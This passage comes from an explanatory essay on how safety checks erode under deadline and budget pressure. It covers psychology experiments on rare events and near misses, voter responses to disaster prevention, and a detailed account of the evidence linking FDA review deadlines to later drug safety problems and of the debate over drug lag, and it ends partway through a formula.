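| 3 | 81% | 5.4% | 89% |
| 4 | 73% | 6.9% | 83% |
| 5 | 66% | 8.2% | 76% |
| 6 | 59% | 9.4% | 69% |
| 7 | 53% | 10.4% | 62% |

There is a 69 percent chance that the first six quarters pass without an accident. By then the check is at 53 percent of its original strength, and the quarterly risk is about five times what it was. The chance that an accident has happened does not pass 50 percent until the end of the ninth quarter. With the check at full strength, reaching that point would take 35 quarters, or nearly nine years.

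The six quiet quarters are very weak evidence that the trimming was safe. The chance of six quiet quarters was 89 percent if the trimmed parts were useless and the risk stayed at 2 percent, and 69 percent if the trimming raised the risk. A manager who started out thinking these two possibilities were equally likely should now put the chance that the trimming was harmless at 56 percent, up from 50 percent.

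The straight line is an assumption that favours the check. Many procedures contain steps that do nothing, and a manager who could identify them could cut those first without raising the risk. A good reform and a dangerous one would probably both have a clean record for the first few quarters.

### Rare events and small samples

The calculation shows what a careful manager should conclude. Psychologists have tested how people actually respond to dangers that seldom show themselves.

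In the 2004 paper *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students a set of choices between gambles. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unmarked buttons and could press each one as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real money.

One of the choices resembles the decision to keep a safety procedure. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better, because the average loss from the gamble was 3.2 points. It was chosen by 64 percent of the students who read the odds, but only 28 percent of those who learned by pressing buttons.

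Much of the difference came from how little the students sampled. For each choice, they typically pressed the buttons about 15 times and divided the presses roughly evenly between the two. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the large loss. Across all six problems, 78 percent of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied.

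The choices closely matched those in an earlier experiment in which people chose repeatedly and received a payoff each time. Critics replied that the students might have judged their samples sensibly but drawn misleading ones. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even after allowing for this. A misleading sample is enough to cause problems for someone running a safety procedure, since six quarters is a small sample. The dispute matters more for the remedy, because good statistics from many hospitals or plants would correct for a small sample but might not do much for a manager who has seen the true odds and still discounts the danger.

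The stakes in these experiments were small, at two cents a point. A surgeon who has once operated on the wrong patient might well give that possibility too much weight for years.

### Near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents and reveal some of the same dangers, so they are opportunities to learn. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure, and argue that people tend to waste these opportunities.

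In one study, Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed. In a later experiment, they gave everyone the same data on failures but told only some people about earlier near misses. Those people made riskier choices and felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure.

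How people describe a near miss to themselves seems to matter a great deal. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger next time. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. AIHA, an American association of workplace-health specialists, similarly tells its members in published advice that most people take near misses for false alarms until something bad happens.

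A near-miss log can include both a wrong dose that a nurse caught before the patient received it and a wrong dose that the patient received but happened to tolerate. Staff can easily treat both events as reassuring because neither patient was harmed. But the check worked only in the first case, and the second is a reason to strengthen it.

### Do voters want prevention?

Voters elect the legislators who decide what agencies must report. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward governments for preventing disasters. They compared federal spending with the vote share of the president's party in about 3,000 counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

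Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. Yet they estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average over projects the government chose to fund, and they point out that the next project might return less.

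One of their own results suggests a different explanation. Voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, gained no votes either. So voters may just like receiving money, and their indifference to flood defences may have little to do with how hard it is to see a flood that didn't happen.

More recent surveys also suggest that voters care about prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Most people in the more sceptical groups, such as those with little trust in government, also favoured prevention. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. A policy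 brief on separate research, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would reward prevention but seldom hear about it, whereas relief follows a disaster already in the news. Their survey told people what prevention was and asked them to weigh it against relief, which few voters do before an election. Both studies could therefore be right, since people may favour prevention when asked and still vote without thinking about it.

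Publishing averted harms next to the costs might win support for a safety procedure if voters lack information, but it wouldn't change many votes if they mostly want payments they can spend.

### Why cutting corners seldom ends in disaster

Short-term pressure does not always lead companies into the capability trap. If it did, far more of them would collapse. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) cites a survey in which 78 percent of senior executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Yet most large accounting studies find that companies that meet earnings targets tend to perform better. Repenning, who had helped develop the idea of the trap, needed to explain why so many companies avoid it.

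The new model again treats capability as something that builds up and wears away:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \rho e_C - \frac{C}{\tau}$$

Here $C$ is capability, $e_C$ is the effort people put into it, $\rho$ is how much capability each unit of effort builds, and $\tau$ is how long capability lasts on average without upkeep. Revenue depends on capability and on the effort put into earning money now. When revenue falls short, managers can move effort out of capability to make up the difference. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how strongly they do so, and in the simulations it ranges from 0, where managers consider only capability, to 2, where they try to cover the whole shortfall.

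If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the company always recovers. If it is higher, capability has a tipping point. As long as capability stays above that point, the company rebuilds after a bad spell and loses almost nothing from the smoothing. Below it, lost capability reduces revenue, managers cut investment further to compensate, and capability falls towards zero. The more strongly managers react to a shortfall, the smaller the loss of capability needed to tip the company into decline. In one pair of simulations with $\gamma=1.5$, a company recovered from a 25 percent shock to its revenue but not from a 30 percent one.

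Managers get little warning of this. A manager who cuts training in the first downturn and meets the target will probably cut maintenance in the next, and may be praised both times. Rahmandad and colleagues also ran the model 1,000 times for each of many combinations of management style and market volatility. When markets were volatile, most of the companies that reacted strongly to shortfalls failed. The survivors had smooth revenue and looked well managed, though many had just been lucky. Anyone who studied only the survivors would conclude that reacting strongly worked.

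These results come from simulation, so the particular thresholds aren't evidence about hospitals or regulators. But the model weakens the case for alarm at every shortcut, because a review office that hurries through one backlog and then returns to full checking may lose very little. A study could correctly find that hurrying once did no harm, but that finding wouldn't show what would happen if the office hurried every year.

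The comparison with companies does not extend to recovery. In the model, managers put effort back into capability once revenue improves. In the trimming example, good results prompt the next cut, so nobody has a reason to rebuild the check until an accident happens.

### After an accident

Accidents bring safety procedures back, sometimes in stricter form, as in Britain after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. But people may strengthen protection only against the kind of harm that has just happened. Healy and Malhotra's spending figures suggest this happened in the United States after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Federal spending on preparedness, including grants to fire departments, rose from $1.75 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 in the three years before the 2004 election. The grants made up most of the later figure, and most of them were related to terrorism.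 Excluding firefighting, preparedness spending fell from $1.59 per person to $0.53.

Counties that suffered more damage from natural disasters received more relief but no detectable increase in preparedness spending. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that public criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help the victims. That criticism was partly why the government shifted its attention towards relief.

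Even when an accident restores the right procedure in full, the benefit may not last. Suppose that in the trimming example every accident brings the check back to full strength, and the organisation starts trimming again after the next quiet quarter. Accidents will then happen every 10.4 quarters on average, instead of every 50 if the check stayed at full strength. Over the long run the check will average about 58 percent of full strength, so the organisation will put 42 percent less effort into checking and have nearly five times as many accidents. If the accidents are minor, that may be worthwhile. If the first accident permanently stops the trimming, the rate returns to one in 50 quarters.

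## What did review deadlines do to drug approval?

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has reviewed the evidence and approved the drug. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how long the agency took to approve drugs than about the ones it refused. In 1992 Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Under the act, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA employ more reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to finish most reviews by a deadline.

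Drug review is a useful test of the incentive models because some of the harms that reviewers miss eventually leave a record. If a drug turns out to be dangerous, the company may withdraw it or the FDA may add a warning. Researchers can then check how close to the deadline the FDA approved it.

### What the FDA must tell Congress

The U.S. Code's *Reauthorization; reporting requirements* requires the FDA to report on its review goals to two committees of Congress within 120 days of the end of each fiscal year. The agency must count the applications each division received, explain changes in the staff hours a review takes, and give the most common reasons for missing goals. It must also analyse the difference between the number of applications filed and the number approved, allowing for those still pending and those that ran late. It doesn't have to state how many drugs its reviewers refused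 as unsafe.

Since 2017, the FDA has also had to file a corrective action report. The FDA must give "a detailed justification" for any goal it missed and describe the circumstances. If it met every goal, it must instead recommend ways to "improve and streamline" the review process. Officials must discuss the reports at a public hearing if the committees request it. None of these rules requires the FDA to count approved drugs that later harmed patients or estimate the harms its reviews prevented.

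The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 leaves out the monitoring of drugs already on sale, because the goals don't cover that work. The FDA has also promised to modernise its drug safety system, and the report lists what it did towards that during the year. A few of the goals do concern safety, but they only set times. For example, at least six weeks before the deadline for an urgent drug, or eight weeks for an ordinary one, reviewers should tell the company which extra studies it will have to run after approval. The FDA aims to do this in 80 percent of cases. Congress can learn from these figures whether companies got their notice on time, but not whether the extra studies protected anyone.

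### The goals today

The FDA gives priority to a drug if patients have no satisfactory alternative or if the drug would be a significant improvement on existing ones. It aims to act on 90 percent of priority applications within six months and 90 percent of standard ones within ten. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the clock starts 60 days after submission, because the FDA first checks that the application is complete. The targets for those drugs are therefore about eight and twelve months from submission.

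The FDA can act on an application, and so meet its goal, either by approving it or by sending the company a letter listing what is wrong. The company can then fix the problems and apply again. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 76 percent of the priority ones and 68 percent of the standard ones in the first round, according to preliminary figures. Reviewers working to a deadline evidently still turn down many applications.

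The FDA met all ten of its review goals for fiscal 2024. By the end of September 2025, it was meeting eight of the ten for fiscal 2025 and missing the other two by one late decision each. In one of those two categories, six of seven reviews (86 percent) were on time, which counts as a miss.

The current agreement runs until the end of September 2027. The FDA must negotiate the next one with the drug companies, publish minutes of the meetings, and talk to patient and consumer groups at least once a month during the negotiations. It must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. The reporting duties lapse on 31 January 2028 unless Congress renews them. Congress has renewed the fee programme every five years so far.

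### Approvals pile up at the deadline

The first agreement gave the FDA 12 months to review a standard drug and six to review a priority one. The 1997 renewal cut the standard limit to ten months, phased in by 2002. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out that no law obliges the FDA to meet these dates. But *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) describes an understanding that Congress would not renew the fees if the FDA failed to meet its goals.

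They also noticed that this kind of target makes one date matter much more than the others. In the eleventh month of a 12-month review, the FDA has a strong reason to finish. After the twelfth month, the drug can no longer count towards the 90 percent, so the FDA has much less reason to hurry. A target for the average review time would not have this effect, because saving a day on any drug, however late, would improve the average.

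If the FDA responds to that incentive, approvals should bunch just before the deadline and thin out after it. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting, adjusting for FDA staff size, the year and the company. The table gives some of the results for drugs with a deadline, as multiples of a common baseline within each type of review.

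| Type of review | Two months before | Deadline month | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Priority, 6 months** | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| **Standard, 12 months** | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| **Standard, 10 months** | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before PDUFA, approvals did not peak at any of the deadline months. When the limit for standard drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak moved with it, which is hard to explain unless the deadline itself influenced when drugs were approved.

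The bunching before deadlines is imperfect. Priority drugs also had a high chance of approval in the seventh month, just after the deadline, and the drop after the ten-month limit is too small to rule out chance. The data also exclude drugs the FDA never approved, so they don't show whether refusals bunch before deadlines too. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that refusals follow a different pattern, because a refusal before the deadline returns the work to the company and carries less risk to the FDA's reputation.

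### The first safety study and its corrections

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published evidence in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that bunching approvals before deadlines does harm. Bunching would be harmless if reviewers had finished their work and had only paperwork left. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with other drugs approved since PDUFA began. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or later received a black-box warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label.

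Carpenter's team first found severe problems in 14 percent of the deadline drugs and 3 percent of the others. The FDA objected that some of the data were wrong. In July, Carpenter admitted mistakes in a letter to the journal, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The team had missed "four or five" black-box warnings, but Carpenter said the FDA's own records had also missed many. With the corrections, severe problems affected 15 percent of 88 deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* puts the figures at 20 percent and 9.7 percent when problems up to the end of 2007 are included.

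The FDA published its own count of problems among the same groups of 88 and 226 drugs, also through the end of 2007. It counted withdrawals and new boxed warnings separately.

| Who counted, and what | Deadline drugs | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| **Carpenter's team, either problem, first version** | 14% | 3% |
| **Carpenter's team, either problem, corrected** | 15% | 5% |
| **Carpenter's team, either problem, to end of 2007** | 20% | 9.7% |
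| **FDA, withdrawals** | 5.7% (5 of 88) | 2.7% (6 of 226) |
| **FDA, new boxed warnings** | 11.4% (10 of 88) | 8.4% (19 of 226) |

In the first version, deadline drugs looked nearly five times as risky as the others, and in the last version they looked about twice as risky. The gap stayed between ten and eleven percentage points throughout, so the corrections matter much more for the ratio than for the estimate of how many extra drugs ran into problems.

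The FDA's figures point the same way, but neither difference is statistically significant. If deadlines made no difference, chance would still produce a gap in withdrawals at least this large about one time in five. That doesn't show that the gap is due to chance. Five deadline drugs were withdrawn, compared with the two or three expected if they had been withdrawn at the same rate as the rest. It's very difficult to learn anything firm from a difference of two or three drugs, so we can't tell from the FDA's count whether the deadlines were harmless or quite dangerous.

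### A second study, and a second objection

The 2012 paper used a larger sample and controlled for more factors. Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 new drugs that companies submitted between 1993 and 2006, and compared those approved in the deadline month or the month before with the rest. They controlled for the disease each drug treats, because some diseases call for riskier drugs, and for the drug's priority status, the year, the company's experience and the number of drugs the FDA had already approved for that disease.

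The odds of a safety withdrawal (the number of drugs withdrawn divided by the number not withdrawn) were 6.9 times as high for deadline drugs as for other drugs. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high. When an event is rare, an odds ratio like these is close to the ratio of the probabilities. Deadline drugs also drew more safety alerts. Companies were somewhat more likely to discontinue a form of a deadline drug, such as a particular tablet, but that difference could easily be chance.

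The figure of 6.9 for withdrawals is very imprecise. The published standard errors give a plausible range from about 1.5 to 32 for that ratio, and from about 1.2 to 8.7 for the ratio for black-box warnings. Withdrawals are so rare (the FDA counted only 11 among its 314 drugs) that moving one or two from one group to the other would change the estimate considerably. The FDA's raw counts, treated the same way, give a ratio of 2.2 with a plausible range from about 0.7 to 7.4, which includes both 6.9 and no effect (a ratio of 1).

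Carpenter and colleagues tried several other methods. In one, they matched deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, so that the result would depend less on the form of the model. The strength of the link varied by method, but they never found that deadline drugs did significantly better.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, the economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 data contain clear errors and that the analysis omits obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected the data and allowed for those differences, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Clark Nardinelli worked at the FDA and had also written to the journal during the 2008 dispute, so this was partly an agency defending its own decisions. Carpenter's team was defending a result it had already had to correct once. There were so few serious events that two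 careful analyses could reach different answers.

A separate team later found the same pattern in newer drugs. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports on work by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, who followed 222 new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of 11.7 years. About a third of the drugs had a safety event after approval, and the rate was significantly higher for those approved near a deadline. Almost all of the 123 events were warnings, and only three were withdrawals. The larger number of events makes the finding statistically stronger, but it is less informative about the worst outcomes.

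### Hard cases or hurried ones?

Drugs approved near a deadline might turn out worse even if nobody rushed them. The FDA can approve an easy case early, but a hard one is more likely to take all the time available. Suppose 3 percent of easy drugs and 12 percent of hard ones later have safety problems. If the FDA approves the easy ones early and the hard ones at the deadline, the deadline group will have safety problems four times as often.

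One result from Downing's study fits this explanation well. Drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer safety problems, according to Flatland, a Kansas City news site. The researchers suggest that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety. A fast review is therefore not a bad sign in itself, whatever effect the deadline has.

But difficulty alone doesn't explain why drugs approved after the deadline did better. Their reviews took even longer, so if slow reviews just meant hard cases, these drugs should have had at least as many problems. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues found in 2007 that the record of deadline drugs differed substantially from that of drugs approved later or very early. A late approval often follows a second round in which the company answers the FDA's questions, and the extra evidence may make the drug or its label safer. If so, the better record of late drugs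 shows that more review helps, but not that the deadline made anyone careless.

The 2012 team also compared deadline drugs with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before PDUFA, when there was no deadline, and the result again agreed with their main finding. This comparison handles the problem of hard cases better, because a difficult application would also have taken 11 or 12 months in 1985. Its weakness is that medicine, the FDA's staff and the tracking of side effects all changed between the two periods.

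If hurrying causes harm, it probably does so near the end of the review. The FDA and the company usually settle the label in the final weeks, including its warnings and which patients shouldn't take the drug. In a 2003 survey by the health department's Inspector General, some FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications and of a "rush to finalize drug labels". The FDA may also call in a committee of outside experts late in the review. Carpenter and colleagues found that these committees reviewed a smaller share of drugs after deadlines began. They also seemed to review fewer of the drugs approved just before a deadline, though that result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

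On this account, the deadlines mostly harm the advice that comes with the drug. If the label doesn't yet carry the right warning, a patient with a heart condition might take a medicine that is fine for everybody else. A few more weeks of review might have improved the label without changing the decision to approve. This would also be erosion in the strict sense, because nobody had decided that outside advice or careful labelling mattered less. The shorter review itself was not erosion, since Congress and the FDA had openly agreed to it.

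There is also some evidence against this account. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, looked for signs during a review that a drug would later receive a boxed warning or be withdrawn for safety reasons. Drugs with priority status, or with a boxed warning from the start, were more likely to have these problems, but most of the other information they could easily measure didn't help predict them. They conclude that reviewers might not be able to prevent such problems with the data they have, in which case extra weeks of reading would be of little use. However, the study couldn't easily measure how well an expert committee had debated a label, which is where the staff said they were short of time.

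The amount of harm is even less certain. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that each safety withdrawal is associated with about 29,700 extra reports of side effects in patients who died and 161,000 in patients who were hospitalized. Doctors and manufacturers file these reports when they suspect a link, without having to show that the drug was responsible, and many side effects go unreported. The researchers offer the figures only as a sign that withdrawals reflect real suffering, not to estimate how many people the deadlines harmed. They also accept that the benefits of quicker approval may have outweighed the harm.

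### Before and after 1992

A more obvious test is whether more drugs turned out to be dangerous after PDUFA began. Several comparisons of withdrawal rates found no rise after 1992. Defenders can fairly point out that withdrawals should have risen sharply if deadlines had badly damaged the FDA's judgement.

A study by Cassie Frank, David Himmelstein and colleagues, which counted black-box warnings as well as withdrawals, did find an increase in the era of faster approval. PNHP, an American doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, has publicised the study. A member of Public Citizen, a consumer group, commented that drugs which later left the market used to spend about three years in review and now spent about one. That comparison proves little by itself, because average review times fell for new drugs in general, from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. They would have fallen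 for the drugs that were later withdrawn even if faster review had nothing to do with the withdrawals.

Neither kind of comparison over time can isolate the effect of the deadlines. The fees that came with them helped pay for many more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and the extra staff may have made reviews better as well as quicker. A steady rate of withdrawals could therefore mean that deadlines did no harm, or that the new reviewers made up for the harm. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues explain in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* that a law passed in 2007 also gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs on sale and to demand new studies. The number of warnings can therefore go up because the FDA has got better at finding problems.

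Comparing drugs approved near their deadlines with others approved in the same period avoids most of this, since all of them benefited from the new staff and the same monitoring. The overall withdrawal rate can also stay level while the deadline drugs do worse, if the rest do better. So the studies that found no rise in withdrawals and those that found problems near deadlines may both be right.

### The deadline or the report?

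So far this section has covered the effect of a deadline. A one-sided report might have its own effect, but the two are hard to separate in this case. By 2000 the FDA was already publishing its results against the goals, and it was proud to be ahead of schedule, with 51 percent of standard applications meeting the new ten-month limit against a target of 30 percent. The deadline and a report that counts late reviews both give the agency a reason to finish by the end of the tenth month, so the pile-up would look the same whichever caused it.

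The fees also make it harder to tell whether public reporting itself hurried the FDA. In 2008 they covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on new drug reviews. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the threat to that money was certain, measurable and quick to arrive, whereas the damage from a poor decision was uncertain, badly measured and slow. They add that anyone can see a missed deadline. Their argument is close to James Reason's point about production and safety, and the annual report is part of how Congress sees missed deadlines. But the threat to its budget might have hurried the FDA just as much if the agency had sent its figures privately to the companies paying the fees.

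The threat may also have been weaker than it sounded. The FDA began to follow the goals less strictly in the spring of 2008, and Congress still renewed the programme in 2012.

The corrective action report would make a cleaner test because it requires explanations without changing the deadlines. But Congress added it in 2017, and the studies that found more safety problems near deadlines cover drugs approved no later than 2010, so nobody can use them to judge the effect of requiring explanations. A researcher could check whether approvals bunched more tightly or expert committees met less often after 2017, but would have to account for everything else that changed at the FDA in those years.

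The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most performance plans for reviewers, the staff who read the trial data, do not include the review goals. In the multitask model, a reviewer who gains nothing from speed keeps checking as carefully as before. The finding therefore counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a reviewer who finishes late loses a bonus or a good appraisal. A division head who has to account for late reviews could still put pressure on reviewers, and the bunching of approvals suggests that the deadline affects them somehow.

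There is strong evidence that the deadline affected the timing of approvals, and suggestive but disputed evidence that it affected safety. There is no separate estimate of the effect of the FDA's annual report. If the deadline and the money account for most of the effect, adding a count of averted harms to the report would leave both in place, and approvals would probably still cluster in the final month before the deadline.

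## Is drug regulation biased the other way?

Many economists believe that drug regulators are too slow because the public blames them for approving a dangerous drug but hardly notices when they hold back a good one. If so, the record was one-sided long before Congress asked the FDA to account for late reviews, because it showed what approved drugs did to patients but not what happened to people still waiting for a drug. On this view, figures on delay help correct that bias.

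### The patients nobody can name

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website critical of the agency, illustrates this incentive with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a new drug makes Tommy gravely ill, television reporters film him in a hospital bed and viewers blame the officials who approved it. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors may never find out that the drug exists. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore worry much more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one.

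The two mistakes also differ in how long they last. When a bad drug is on the market, patients suffer and complain, and doctors eventually review it. Nobody complains about a drug they have never heard of, so a mistaken refusal can last for years. The critics conclude that lawmakers should guard more carefully against mistaken refusals than mistaken approvals. They would accept hundreds of extra deaths from bad drugs if that saved thousands of patients who now die waiting.

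Milton Friedman, quoted by the economics website Econlib, said that an official who turns down a drug that might have saved millions of lives faces no consequences, while one who approves a drug with bad effects loses their job. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA*, says that FDA officials are doing the best they can under these incentives, in which case replacing them would change nothing.

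The critics also want people to count the harm done by delaying approval. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks how many people died yesterday waiting for a newly approved drug that will start saving lives tomorrow. If a drug prevents 4,000 deaths a year, each month of delay results in about 330 deaths that it would have prevented.

Some evidence comes from inside the FDA. Henry Miller, a doctor who worked there from 1979 to 1994, led the team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin. The team was ready to approve it after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the insulin was safe and effective but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". This is one man's recollection, and it predates the FDA's user-fee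 deadlines. But it fits the reputation models, in which reviewers do whatever other people take as a sign of competence, in this case working slowly.

### Thalidomide

Friedman's example of a drug that could ruin an official was thalidomide, but the FDA never approved it for sale in that period. *New Rules for New Drugs* recounts that doctors in Europe were prescribing it widely while the FDA was still checking its safety. Reports of nerve damage worried Frances Kelsey, an FDA official, and the drug stayed off the American market. In late 1961, doctors abroad linked it to severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it, and President Kennedy later gave Kelsey a medal.

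When an official blocks a drug, people usually can't see what would have happened if it had been approved. With thalidomide they could, because it was sold in Europe. If European regulators had been equally cautious, people might remember thalidomide, if at all, as a useful medicine that bureaucracy kept off the market.

But Kelsey was concerned about nerve damage, and the worst harm was to unborn children. The delay averted that harm because it lasted until news of this other danger arrived from abroad. A reviewer who made an estimate from the nerve reports alone would have left out most of the delay's benefits.

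Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have passed the stricter drug law of 1962 without thalidomide. Yet the FDA had kept the drug off the market under the old law. (Some American doctors had received it for experiments, which the old law barely regulated.)

### The drug lag

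Before 1962, a company had to show that its drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to block it. A law passed that year also required proof that the drug worked and removed the time limit.

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman built a statistical model of the earlier years using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the law. The number fell much less in Britain, which didn't have the law. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for each British one in 1960–61, but 0.52 in 1966–71.

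Peltzman argues that most of the drugs lost in this fall would have been useful. If doctors had been prescribing new drugs because of false claims, they would have stopped once they saw the results, but sales of new drugs generally held steady. He estimates that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared and about $50 million from weaker price competition. They saved at most $100 million to $150 million on useless drugs. By his estimate, the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their spending on medicines.

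The argument depends on doctors being able to tell from experience whether a drug works. They often can't, which is one reason for running controlled trials. Peltzman also checked the American Medical Association's drug guide, reading it as harshly as possible. Of 80 new drugs from 1960–62, 16 looked ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with nine of 94 from 1964–70. That suggests the law screened out some bad drugs, though the difference could be chance. The prediction of 41 drugs a year rests on only 15 years of data, and Peltzman left safety to a separate study.

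Critics called the gap between the United States and other countries the drug lag. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. GAO, Congress's auditor, put the average approval time at 20 months in *FDA Drug Approval* and found that some important drugs had been approved faster abroad.

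This is the same kind of evidence that exposed thalidomide, so anyone who counts thalidomide in the FDA's favour should be willing to count the blood-pressure drugs against it. The economist Dale Gieringer estimated that American regulation prevented about 5,000 more casualties per decade than other countries' regulation, or 10,000 more in a worst case. He is quoted in *Quotations*, a collection of economists' criticisms of the FDA.

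*Peltzman Revisited* extends the argument about the lag to the vaccines of 2020 and finds that speeding up their approval had unprecedented net benefits.

### Adding up both mistakes

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues tried to weigh the benefits of faster review under PDUFA against its harms. They used drug sales to estimate how much patients and companies gained from new drugs being sold sooner. The total was $14 billion to $31 billion, of which patients received $7 billion to $20 billion. They calculated that the total was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

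The estimate of harms covers every drug that companies submitted in PDUFA's first two five-year terms and later withdrew for safety reasons. It attributes all the harm from these drugs to PDUFA and assumes they helped nobody. Even so, the estimated loss is only about 56,000 years of life.

The "years of life" gained are sums of money converted at $100,000 a year, and they include the drug companies' profits, so the case for speed is weaker than it first appears. The patients' share alone comes to 70,000 to 200,000 years. According to Bioethics Today's *The value of lives lost and extended*, an earlier version of the study valued the lost years at up to $16.6 billion, or about $300,000 each. At that value, the patients' share falls to between 23,000 and 67,000 years, which might be fewer than the years lost.

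The estimate of 56,000 years lost is weaker still, because it relies on the FDA's incomplete reports of side effects. One of the drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004 and withdrew because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The estimate based on those reports was 1,349 deaths from Vioxx. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues compared patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers, and estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks across the country. If 44 percent were fatal, the lower figure means about 38,700 deaths. At 16.2 years lost per death, that is 627,000 years of life, more than twice the highest estimate of what PDUFA gained.

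These losses count against PDUFA only if a slower review would have prevented them, and nobody knows whether it would. If a slower review had a 23 percent chance of keeping Vioxx off the market, the expected loss would cancel the lowest estimate of PDUFA's gains, and a 50 percent chance would cancel the highest. Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, dismissed Graham's figures as the output of a mathematical model and not real deaths, but the same objection would apply to every estimate of lives lost to delay.

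### How strict should the test be?

Regulators can get drugs to patients sooner by reviewing them faster or by asking for less evidence. The usual standard is a trial that a useless drug would pass no more than 2.5 percent of the time. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked whether this standard is right for every disease.

They gave each mistake a cost per patient, on a scale where death is 1. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for nothing, at a cost of $c_1 = 0.07$. Rejecting a drug that works leaves patients with the disease, at a cost of

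$$c_2=\frac{D+Y}{D+N}$$

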